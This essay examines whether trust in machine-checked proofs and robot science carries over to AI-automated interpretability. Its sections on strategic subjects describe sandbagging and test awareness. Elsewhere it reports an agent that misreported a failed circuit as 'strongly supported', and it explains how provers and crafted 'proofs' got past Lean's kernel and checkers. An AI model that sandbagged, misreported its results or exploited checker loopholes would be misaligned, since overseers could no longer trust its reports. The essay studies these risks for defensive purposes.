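# Why trust in automated mathematics and robot science does not transfer directly to automated interpretability

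## What theorem provers, robot scientists and interpretability researchers each do

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to explain how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that are adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer. Interpretability researchers have begun to hand parts of their work to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and report the results. The researchers then have to decide when to believe those reports. Mathematicians and biologists, who delegated research to machines earlier, have found reasons to believe the results without having to trust the machine. It is less clear how far those reasons apply to the study of neural networks.

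### Three kinds of automated research

A theorem prover is a program that looks for proofs of mathematical statements. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, it might write the numbers as 2a and 2b, add them to get 2a + 2b, rewrite that as 2(a + b), and conclude that the sum is even. If the prover writes these steps in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel can check each step against fixed logical rules and accept or reject the proof, even if nobody knows how the prover found it.

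A robot scientist plans laboratory experiments, carries them out and interprets the measurements. Suppose its software proposes that a yeast gene codes for an enzyme that the cell needs to make a nutrient. The robot grows a strain that lacks the gene, adds the nutrient to some cultures but not to others, and measures how fast each grows. If the strain grows poorly without the nutrient and better with it, the result supports the hypothesis. A robot called Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes in roughly this way in the 2000s.

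An interpretability agent reports what some part of a network does. In 2023, Bills and colleagues showed that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could write plain-language explanations for single neurons in the older GPT-2 (recounted in Barez, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*). A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. An explanation might read "responds to the names of months", and anyone can test it by feeding the network new text with and without months. Other agents look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. Tan (2025) reported in a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code will already search for a circuit when given only the model's name and the kind of circuit.

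A few terms make the three activities comparable. The *subject* is the thing under study, and the *investigator* is the person or system that studies it and reports the result. The *specification* defines what counts as a correct answer. *Ground truth* is an answer that people know independently of the method under test, such as a gene function that biochemists had already established by hand. A *trust arrangement* is a procedure that gives people reason to believe a result without trusting whoever produced it. It usually includes a *checker*, which may be a program, a measurement or a human reviewer.

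| | Theorem proving | Robot science | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | a conjecture | a yeast strain | a neural network |
| Investigator | the prover | the robot and its software | an AI agent |
| Specification | the formal statement | a hypothesis with a predicted measurement | often a loose question, such as "which components handle sarcasm?" |
| Checker | the kernel | repeated measurement with controls | no settled one: reruns, interventions, human review |

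### The analogy as an argument

The hope that interpretability can follow mathematics and biology comes down to this:

1. Mathematicians and laboratory scientists have delegated research to machines and had good reason to believe the results.
2. The reason lay in their trust arrangements, which work even if the machine is unreliable.
3. Interpretability resembles mathematics and laboratory science in the respects that made those arrangements work.
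4. So people can delegate interpretability to AI agents and have good reason to believe the results.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar argument about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, which includes much of interpretability. He argues that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, and that humanity's pretty good record of evaluating normal science is cause for optimism about evaluating this kind of alignment research too. He is more doubtful about conceptual work, which people may be able to evaluate only by thinking about it. He considers even empirical alignment research harder to evaluate than work that aims only to improve a metric.

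The argument for transferring trust depends almost entirely on the claim that these fields are alike, which one can test by asking where a result might go wrong. There are four possibilities: the specification can fail to capture what people wanted to know, the checker can pass a bad answer, the investigator can make mistakes or fabricate something, and the subject can behave in a way that misleads whoever studies it.

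Mathematics and laboratory science give people licence to relax about the investigator. A prover can be a tangle of guesswork, and this does no harm so long as the kernel examines the finished proof. But that licence holds only if the other three places are sound. Someone who argues from proofs and yeast to neural networks is therefore assuming a specification that captures the question, a checker that catches the errors that matter, and a subject with no stake in the outcome. (Even in mathematics the first two have sometimes failed.)

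Interpretability researchers already disagree about the specification, and Barez contrasts two views of what the ground truth should be. Some developers train a system to answer questions about a network's activations and score it on the accuracy of its answers. Barez would instead judge an explanation by whether it lets an expert catch the network's mistakes and whether a repair based on it works. An explanation could score well on accuracy and still sound plausible enough that a doctor doesn't notice the network's diagnosis is wrong.

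The checker is no more secure. Tan describes an agent working on indirect object identification, a standard exercise in which a network has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. The agent's validation step only looked up whether a component was on a list of components, and ran no experiment.

### Why networks are easier to experiment on than nature

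The best case for the analogy is that interpretability researchers have far better access to their subject than biologists have to theirs. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, makes this case most fully by listing the ways in which a neuroscientist's job is harder. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and soon loses access to them, because probes have to come out and organisms die. A researcher with an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to exactly the same neurons the next day. The researcher can also read which neurons connect, how strong each connection is, and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect, and even a complete map would leave out the strength of each connection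 and whether it excites or inhibits.

Interpretability researchers can also study the same network as their colleagues, whereas no two biologists have the same brain to study. Anyone who downloads the image-recognition network InceptionV1 can inspect the unit that others have identified as a car detector and build on their findings about neighbouring units.

Most important for trust, researchers can intervene. To test whether a component matters, they *ablate* it, meaning they switch it off or fix its activation at a neutral value, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions an image generator that stopped drawing trees after researchers ablated certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that they blinded to one enemy without destroying its other skills. A second technique starts from random noise and adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates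 a chosen neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the neuron's activity correlates with dogs and a whole dog's head appears, the neuron detects dogs' heads, but if only an eye appears, it probably responds to eyes and the correlation with dogs was incidental.

For reasons like these, Tan calls mechanistic interpretability, which looks for concrete mechanisms inside networks, a "dream problem" for research agents. Experiments need only a model and some computing power, the tools exist, and many of the claims can be tested causally. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same group, gives an example of how well this can work. An agent had proposed a circuit to explain how models deal with unanswerable questions. When it removed the circuit, the effect was only 0.73 times as large as when it removed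 random components, so the circuit did not explain the behaviour. This control took very little effort, whereas a biologist might need months for a comparable one.

Exact repetition is harder in practice than in principle. Bai and colleagues examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people, and found at least one failure of reproducibility in over 90% of them. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages or code that would not load the model. In one case, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so. The network had returned the same numbers both times. The discrepancy came from the procedure around it, where software experiments remain as fallible as any others.

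Researchers can have access to a computation without knowing what it means. In 2021, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* pointed out that the early visual layers of InceptionV1 contain about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain, so researchers could study every one. That advantage is smaller with language models. Barez notes that researchers have since extracted millions of features, or candidate units of meaning, from production models, and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Experiments on models are easy to run, but they help most once someone has specified exactly what to test.

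### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed terms for this difficulty in a 2024 essay, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adopts and extends these terms, placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

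People can supervise some fuzzy tasks without difficulty. For example, they find it hard to say precisely what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise buses easily, so they can supervise a machine that does the same. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how much an experiment on one specially prepared model reveals about whether a different, more capable model is secretly pursuing its own goal. A reviewer may have a firm opinion on this and still be wrong in the same direction every time.

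*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI systems, gives a rough test of whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the description, and each writes a program to check answers. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one program will pass the other. Theorem proving meets this standard once the statement is in a formal language. The task "Find the components that handle sarcasm" does not meet it, because an agent's answer could pass any one expert's check and fail the others. One expert might measure how far sarcasm detection drops when the components are turned off, another might require the same explanation to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar text, and a third might require it to hold in a second network.

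Better wording would fix only part of this. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a series on evaluating AI capabilities, points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. "Does this model intend to deceive its users?" is a fairly clear question that is very hard to check. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. An engineer can load a test bridge until it breaks, but nobody can responsibly release a possibly dangerous model to find out whether the explanation that cleared it was correct.

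Looking back over 2025 in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike concedes that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite months of effort. He is still fairly optimistic. He thinks researchers can get around much of the problem by making some areas of alignment research measurable and having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication is a strong defence against some kinds of error, but it offers little protection against a flaw that every replication shares.

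### Noise, strategy and honest error

Suppose an AI agent tests whether a model has the knowledge to do something dangerous, and the model scores badly. The model may lack that knowledge, but the low score could also have any of three other causes, which discussions of unreliable research often conflate.

The subject may be *noisy*. The model's answers may vary from one attempt to the next, and this batch may have been poor by chance. Yeast cultures are noisy too, and the remedy is to take more readings. If independent readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the noise tenfold.

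The subject may also be *strategic*, meaning that its behaviour depends on whether someone is studying it, in a way that serves an aim of its own. Laboratory scientists never needed a defence against this when they studied yeast, but a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taking more readings does not correct the error. If the model lowers every score by b, the average of a hundred scores is still too low by b, and the researcher is more confident in it.

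A subject that recognises a test is not necessarily strategic. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that had caused much of the awareness of tests in its model Claude Opus 4.5. After the dataset was removed, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend on observation and that researchers can sometimes trace the cause, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour served any aim of the model's.

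The last possibility is that the *investigator* made an unintended error, such as writing a scoring script that marks correct answers as wrong. Bai and colleagues found an unintended error in an agent's study of indirect object identification. The agent measured how much of the full network's preference for the right name its proposed circuit kept when run alone. A good circuit keeps most of it. This one scored −4.2%, a slight preference for the wrong name, but the agent's report still called the hypothesis "strongly supported". Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion memorised from published work. More runs would not have prevented this error, nor would studying a network with no tendency to deceive, but a reader who compared the score with the report's conclusion would have caught it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that unintended errors like this could be enough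 to make a dangerous model look safe.

Interpretability may be especially useful for studying models that behave strategically, since a model that controls its answers may not control the computations behind them. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda, treats this as an open problem. It asks whether researchers could uncover a sandbagging model's real abilities by altering its activations, and whether methods that read a model's internals might work even on a model that lies convincingly. It also asks how much less effective lie detectors become once developers train models against them, which can happen by accident if a detector's verdicts leak into the training data.

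## Machine-checked proof and the faults found in its checkers

Mathematicians can ignore who produced a formal proof only if they can rely on the checker. In 2026, AI systems helped people find several ways to make a checker accept a false proof.

### How a kernel checks a proof

However the prover searched, it has to hand the kernel a complete formal proof, in which every step follows from a stated rule. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 shows what this involves. Formally, 0 is a number and every number n has a successor, S(n). The numeral 1 is short for S(0), and 2 is short for S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

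- Rule A: n + 0 = n
- Rule B: n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The proof then takes three steps:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), by rule B with n = S(0) and m = 0.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), by rule A with n = S(0).
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), by substituting step 2 into step 1.

Step 3 is the statement 1 + 1 = 2. At each step the kernel only puts the given values into the rule and compares the result with what the prover wrote. A supposed proof that 1 + 1 = 3 would need a false step, such as S(0) + 0 = S(S(0)). Rule A gives S(0) on the right-hand side, so the kernel would reject the proof at that step, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

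Users rarely write such steps by hand. In Lean they type short commands called tactics, which are programs that write the detailed proof for them. A tactic may contain mistakes, but these do little harm as long as the kernel checks the proof it produces. Lean treats each statement as a type, like the types of data in a programming language, and each proof as a program of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* calls this connection the Curry–Howard correspondence.

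### From the four-colour theorem to AI provers

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand, so readers had to trust a program written for that one theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, so readers could trust Coq's general-purpose kernel instead.

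Thomas Hales had a similar problem with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and The Indian Express recounts that referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it after years of review. Hales and his collaborators then checked the proof formally, finishing in 2014. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked people who write formal proofs to check one of his arguments, which too few mathematicians knew the field well enough to judge. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, they established after half a year that it was correct.

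People wrote those formal proofs, and the work was slow. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, told Spektrum that a single textbook page can take days or weeks to formalise. AI provers have removed much of that labour. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, was trained by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. AlphaProof's three included one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025).

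The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on November 20, 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, and its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

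Mathematicians currently believe one of the most important results in their field almost entirely because programs accepted its proof. That is reasonable only if those programs could not have accepted a false proof.

### False proofs that avoided the kernel

A false proof can be accepted if it bypasses the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that this happened at least three times with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. One of the proofs was for a problem in miniF2F and two were for problems in PutnamBench, both benchmarks of formal mathematics. The kernel itself made no error. In older versions of Lean, a faulty search command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's ordinary check.

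Nothing suggests that the model understood what it was doing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so if a scoring program rewards false proofs that look finished, training can make them more common without any intention to mislead. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show that a checker can receive misleading proofs that nobody intended to write.

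People can also exploit such faults to demonstrate them. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long, for which Lean displayed its usual signs that a proof is valid. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definitions or by running compiled code, which is faster. The two methods disagreed about one operation on text. Combining their answers gave a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

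The kernel was sound here too. It had accepted the compiled code's answer as an extra assumption, which anyone could have seen by listing the proof's assumptions in Lean.

Kernels also have faults. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Lean case described below, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found faults in the kernel of Rocq, the system in which Gonthier checked the four-colour theorem. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22, 2026.

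### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, a false proof concerning the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel and a second, independent checker. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 5, for example, gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. By 2021, computers had confirmed this for every number up to nearly 300 billion billion, but nobody had proved it (MIT Technology Review, *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?*, 2021).

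On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language, Rust. The "disproof" relied on a fault that allowed anyone to prove a contradiction, so it did not have to show that some starting number never reaches 1, as a real disproof would.

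In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian quotes the developers' account of what happened next. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

The two checkers had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda performed that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the part that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and a fix came out a week before the report on Lean, so users with a current copy of nanoda were protected against this proof.

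Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz case is consistent with this, since each program had its own bug. But the argument applies mainly to proofs that go wrong by accident. A prover that keeps searching until both checkers accept a proof may find the rare invalid one that gets past both.

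It is not clear whether anyone used the two faults deliberately. An ordinary slip is unlikely, because the proof could reach the kernel fault only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the problem, and it also had to fit the fault in nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was coincidental, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the faults surfaced so close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available, which fits with Hulin's discovery a few days earlier. None of this establishes that the model knew about the nanoda fault beforehand or that Kumar meant to mislead anyone. The developers credit him with discovering the kernel bug.

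The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, also changed more than the one missing check. Its August 10 release made twelve changes to the kernel or closely related code. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), five of these repaired soundness problems and a sixth may have done so. The others mostly added checks that made the kernel stricter. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026), the notes to a test version, lists a further restriction on the kinds of definition that had caused the problem.

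### Checking a proof from someone untrustworthy

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a precaution rather than a claim about AI systems' intentions, but it means that Lean's own developers do not advise people to be less wary of the AI that produced the proof.

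For an honest proof, they consider the ordinary marks of approval in the editor sufficient for everyday use. For a malicious one they recommend a tool called comparator, which they originally built for competitions between AI provers. Lean FRO's *Comparator* describes the procedure, which has four main parts:

1. The user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator checks that the submission proves the same statement and that every definition used in the statement is the same too. Otherwise a submission could redefine addition so that 1 + 1 = 3 came out true.
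2. Comparator builds the submission in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and without isolation these could alter the trusted statement or interfere with the checker. Comparator then exports the finished proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox.
3. The user lists the permitted axioms, meaning the statements that the proof may assume without proving them. Usually these are Lean's three standard axioms. The list rules out a submission that simply assumes the theorem. It also rules out unfinished steps, which Lean records as an axiom, and answers taken on trust from compiled code.
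4. Lean's kernel goes through the whole exported proof again. This catches any theorem that other software recorded as proved without the kernel's approval. The user can have nanoda check the proof as well, in which case a false proof has to get past both.

These steps would have caught most of the faults described above. The list of axioms exposes the Trail of Bits "proof". Hulin's bug worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, so Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) could report that comparator was unaffected. The DeepSeek case is disputed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that fault among those that comparator does not address, and they advise using corrected versions of Lean and inspecting the axioms. Their claim seems inconsistent with the fourth step, because a theorem that never passed the kernel should fail the kernel check in that step.

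The Collatz fault was worse because it survived the export. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could exploit it even through comparator, and urges anyone dealing with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Only the second kernel could have caught this proof, and only if the user had its latest version.

Even a user who follows every step has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that at least one of the kernels is correct, and that comparator, the sandbox and the computer work as they should. The theorem in the trusted file must also be the one the user intended, and no kernel can check that.

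### Why mathematicians can recover from a false proof

A soundness bug in a kernel casts doubt, in principle, on every proof the kernel has accepted. In practice the damage has been limited, largely because the kernel is a small program that anyone can read. Gopinathan could isolate the Collatz fault without permission, and the developers could fix it without understanding how the AI had found it. Anyone could then recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. A valid proof that passed in June should pass again, while the Collatz disproof now fails.

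The same openness lets people build more checkers. Lean FRO (2026) describes a public website where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) introduces a checker of the same name written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker. The paper reports correctness proofs for parts of it, and the work uncovered a soundness bug. But the checkers are not all equally independent. Lean4Lean's handling of the relevant definitions was translated from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz fault too.

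Checking a result in a different proof assistant gives more independence than checking it with a translated kernel. On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He credited the counterexample partly to the model Claude Fable. People checked it in Lean the same day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it separately in Isabelle.

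By November, the people checking the Riemann proof could use several of these defences. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled and passed Lean's kernel again, and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that nanoda and a newer checker, con-leche, also accepted the exported proof. According to Mint, con-leche has been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Users still have to trust the computer that runs it, but they have much stronger assurance than they had in July.

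These defences work best once somebody suspects a problem. The Collatz disproof stood out because most researchers believe the conjecture is true and a refutation would have been major news. A false proof of a minor result that everyone expected to be true might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Mathematicians therefore have to defend themselves against misleading investigators, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The defence is manageable because an attack has to exploit the checking software, which people can inspect and repair without changing the theorem. Changing the kernel, for example, did not affect whether the Collatz conjecture is true. When researchers repair a test for a strategic model, however, the model may behave differently once the test has changed.

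## When the formal statement is not the intended theorem

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so somebody has to compare the statement with the question. Mathematicians have made mistakes in this comparison, and in one well-known case the question existed in two versions.

### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. On November 30, 2025, Lean users learned that Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 by itself. The problem had been open for almost 30 years.

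It concerns sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7. Their powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64, then 1, 7, 49, 343. Which whole numbers can you make by adding some of these together, if you use each power of each base at most once? For example, 20 is 16 + 4, and 12 is 7 + 4 + 1. Erdős asked whether you can make every sufficiently large number from any set of different bases d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

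1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7 the left-hand side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

Three papers pose the problem with different conditions. In 1996 Erdős, Burr, Graham and Li allowed the sums to use only dᵏ and higher powers of each base d, for any k ≥ 1, so the number 1 is never available. They also required that no number greater than 1 divide all the bases. Erdős left out this requirement in two problem collections that he published alone in 1997. Without it, the bases could all be even, and if 1 were also unavailable, no sum could be odd. So the answer to the 1997 question can be yes only if 1 counts as a power of each base, which is the version Aristotle proved.

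Once 1 is available, a known result called Brown's criterion solves the problem. It applies when the available numbers are listed in increasing order, starting with 1. If each number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list, with each entry used at most once. For powers of 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The entries before 16 add up to 26, so 16 is well below the limit of 27.

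The general argument is almost as short:

1. Let *a* be the next number on the list. For each base d, let dᵉ be the smallest power not yet listed, so that dᵉ ≥ a.
2. The listed powers of d are 1, d, …, dᵉ⁻¹. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (a − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)]. The bracket is at least 1, so the total is at least a − 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

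This argument fails for the 1996 version. If you remove the 1s from the list for 3, 4 and 7, step 3 guarantees only that the earlier numbers add up to at least a − 4. That bound is too weak to rule out gaps, so the proof needs a different idea.

Lean users discussed the proof in a chat thread, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, first wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked, but that it was about as hard as a competition problem and did not appear to bear on the 1996 version. He thought Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation.

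Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalisation that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Bloom places the fault earlier, in the 1997 collections. If he is right, even a faithful translation into Lean would have produced the same easy theorem. Buzzard also suspected a problem in Google DeepMind's formal statement, so there may have been more than one fault. In either case, the kernel checked the proof correctly, and the confusion was about which problem the proof solved.

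### An audit of five benchmarks

Experts examined problem 124 quickly because a machine had apparently solved an old open problem. Most formal statements get much less attention. To find out how many are faulty, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks that developers use to train or test provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Each pairs problems in ordinary language with statements in Lean. Counting copies and corrected editions, the audit covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems.

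They wrote seven automatic checkers. One looks for subtractions of natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. When the checker finds a subtraction, it tries to prove from the problem's hypotheses that the true difference can't be negative, and warns only if the proof fails. Other checkers look for possible division by zero, for hypotheses that contradict each other, and for values that make the theorem false.

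A problem from FormalMath shows what can go wrong. It concerns two sets. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that M lies inside N and that N contains something more. The Lean statement uses natural numbers throughout, which changes N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
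|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these numbers and also 1, so the theorem is true. In Lean, N starts at 5 and does not contain 2, so the formal statement is false and no prover could prove it.

Errors can also make a problem too easy. One CombiBench problem concerned an infinite word with smallest period N, meaning that the word repeats every N letters and not at any shorter interval. The Lean statement ruled out every period below N, including zero. But shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the hypotheses. A prover could therefore derive the theorem from the contradiction, without using any combinatorics. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

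The checkers produced 4,833 findings in total. About 400 came with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample, that the statement was defective. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading these counts as error rates. Many findings are only warnings, and the audit counted copies of the same benchmark separately. For example, two editions of miniF2F contain the same formal statements sorted into different groups, so the same 74 findings appear twice. Half of the certified defects also come from ProverBench files that assert some facts as axioms instead of leaving them for the prover to establish.

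The defects affect provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the certified cases by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise a prover's score instead, so a benchmark containing both kinds of defect can produce a plausible score because the errors offset each other.

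The checkers detect suspicious arithmetic, but they cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the problem's author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore asked language models to compare the ordinary and formal versions of 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The models did worst on formal statements that encoded something different from the original, rather than omitting part of it. The models can narrow down where to look, but people still have to make the final judgement.

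### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it had formalised many of the proofs in Lean and would add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (November 29, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to OpenAI's repository. The share may have risen since OpenAI first gave that figure.

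Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the faults in an internal audit, whereas Infobae says that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the revisions covered theorem statements and hypotheses as well as proofs. A kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it would accept a valid proof of a theorem with the wrong hypotheses.

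Nobody seems to have published how many results independent mathematicians have confirmed. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, who later rechecked the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have not been formalised, which are the majority, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve too.

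Failed attempts matter much more for unformalised results. A formal proof is as good on the model's thousandth attempt as on its first. But if a model writes thousands of informal arguments and people select the ones that look convincing, some of those will be wrong, and readers can't estimate how many without knowing what was left out.

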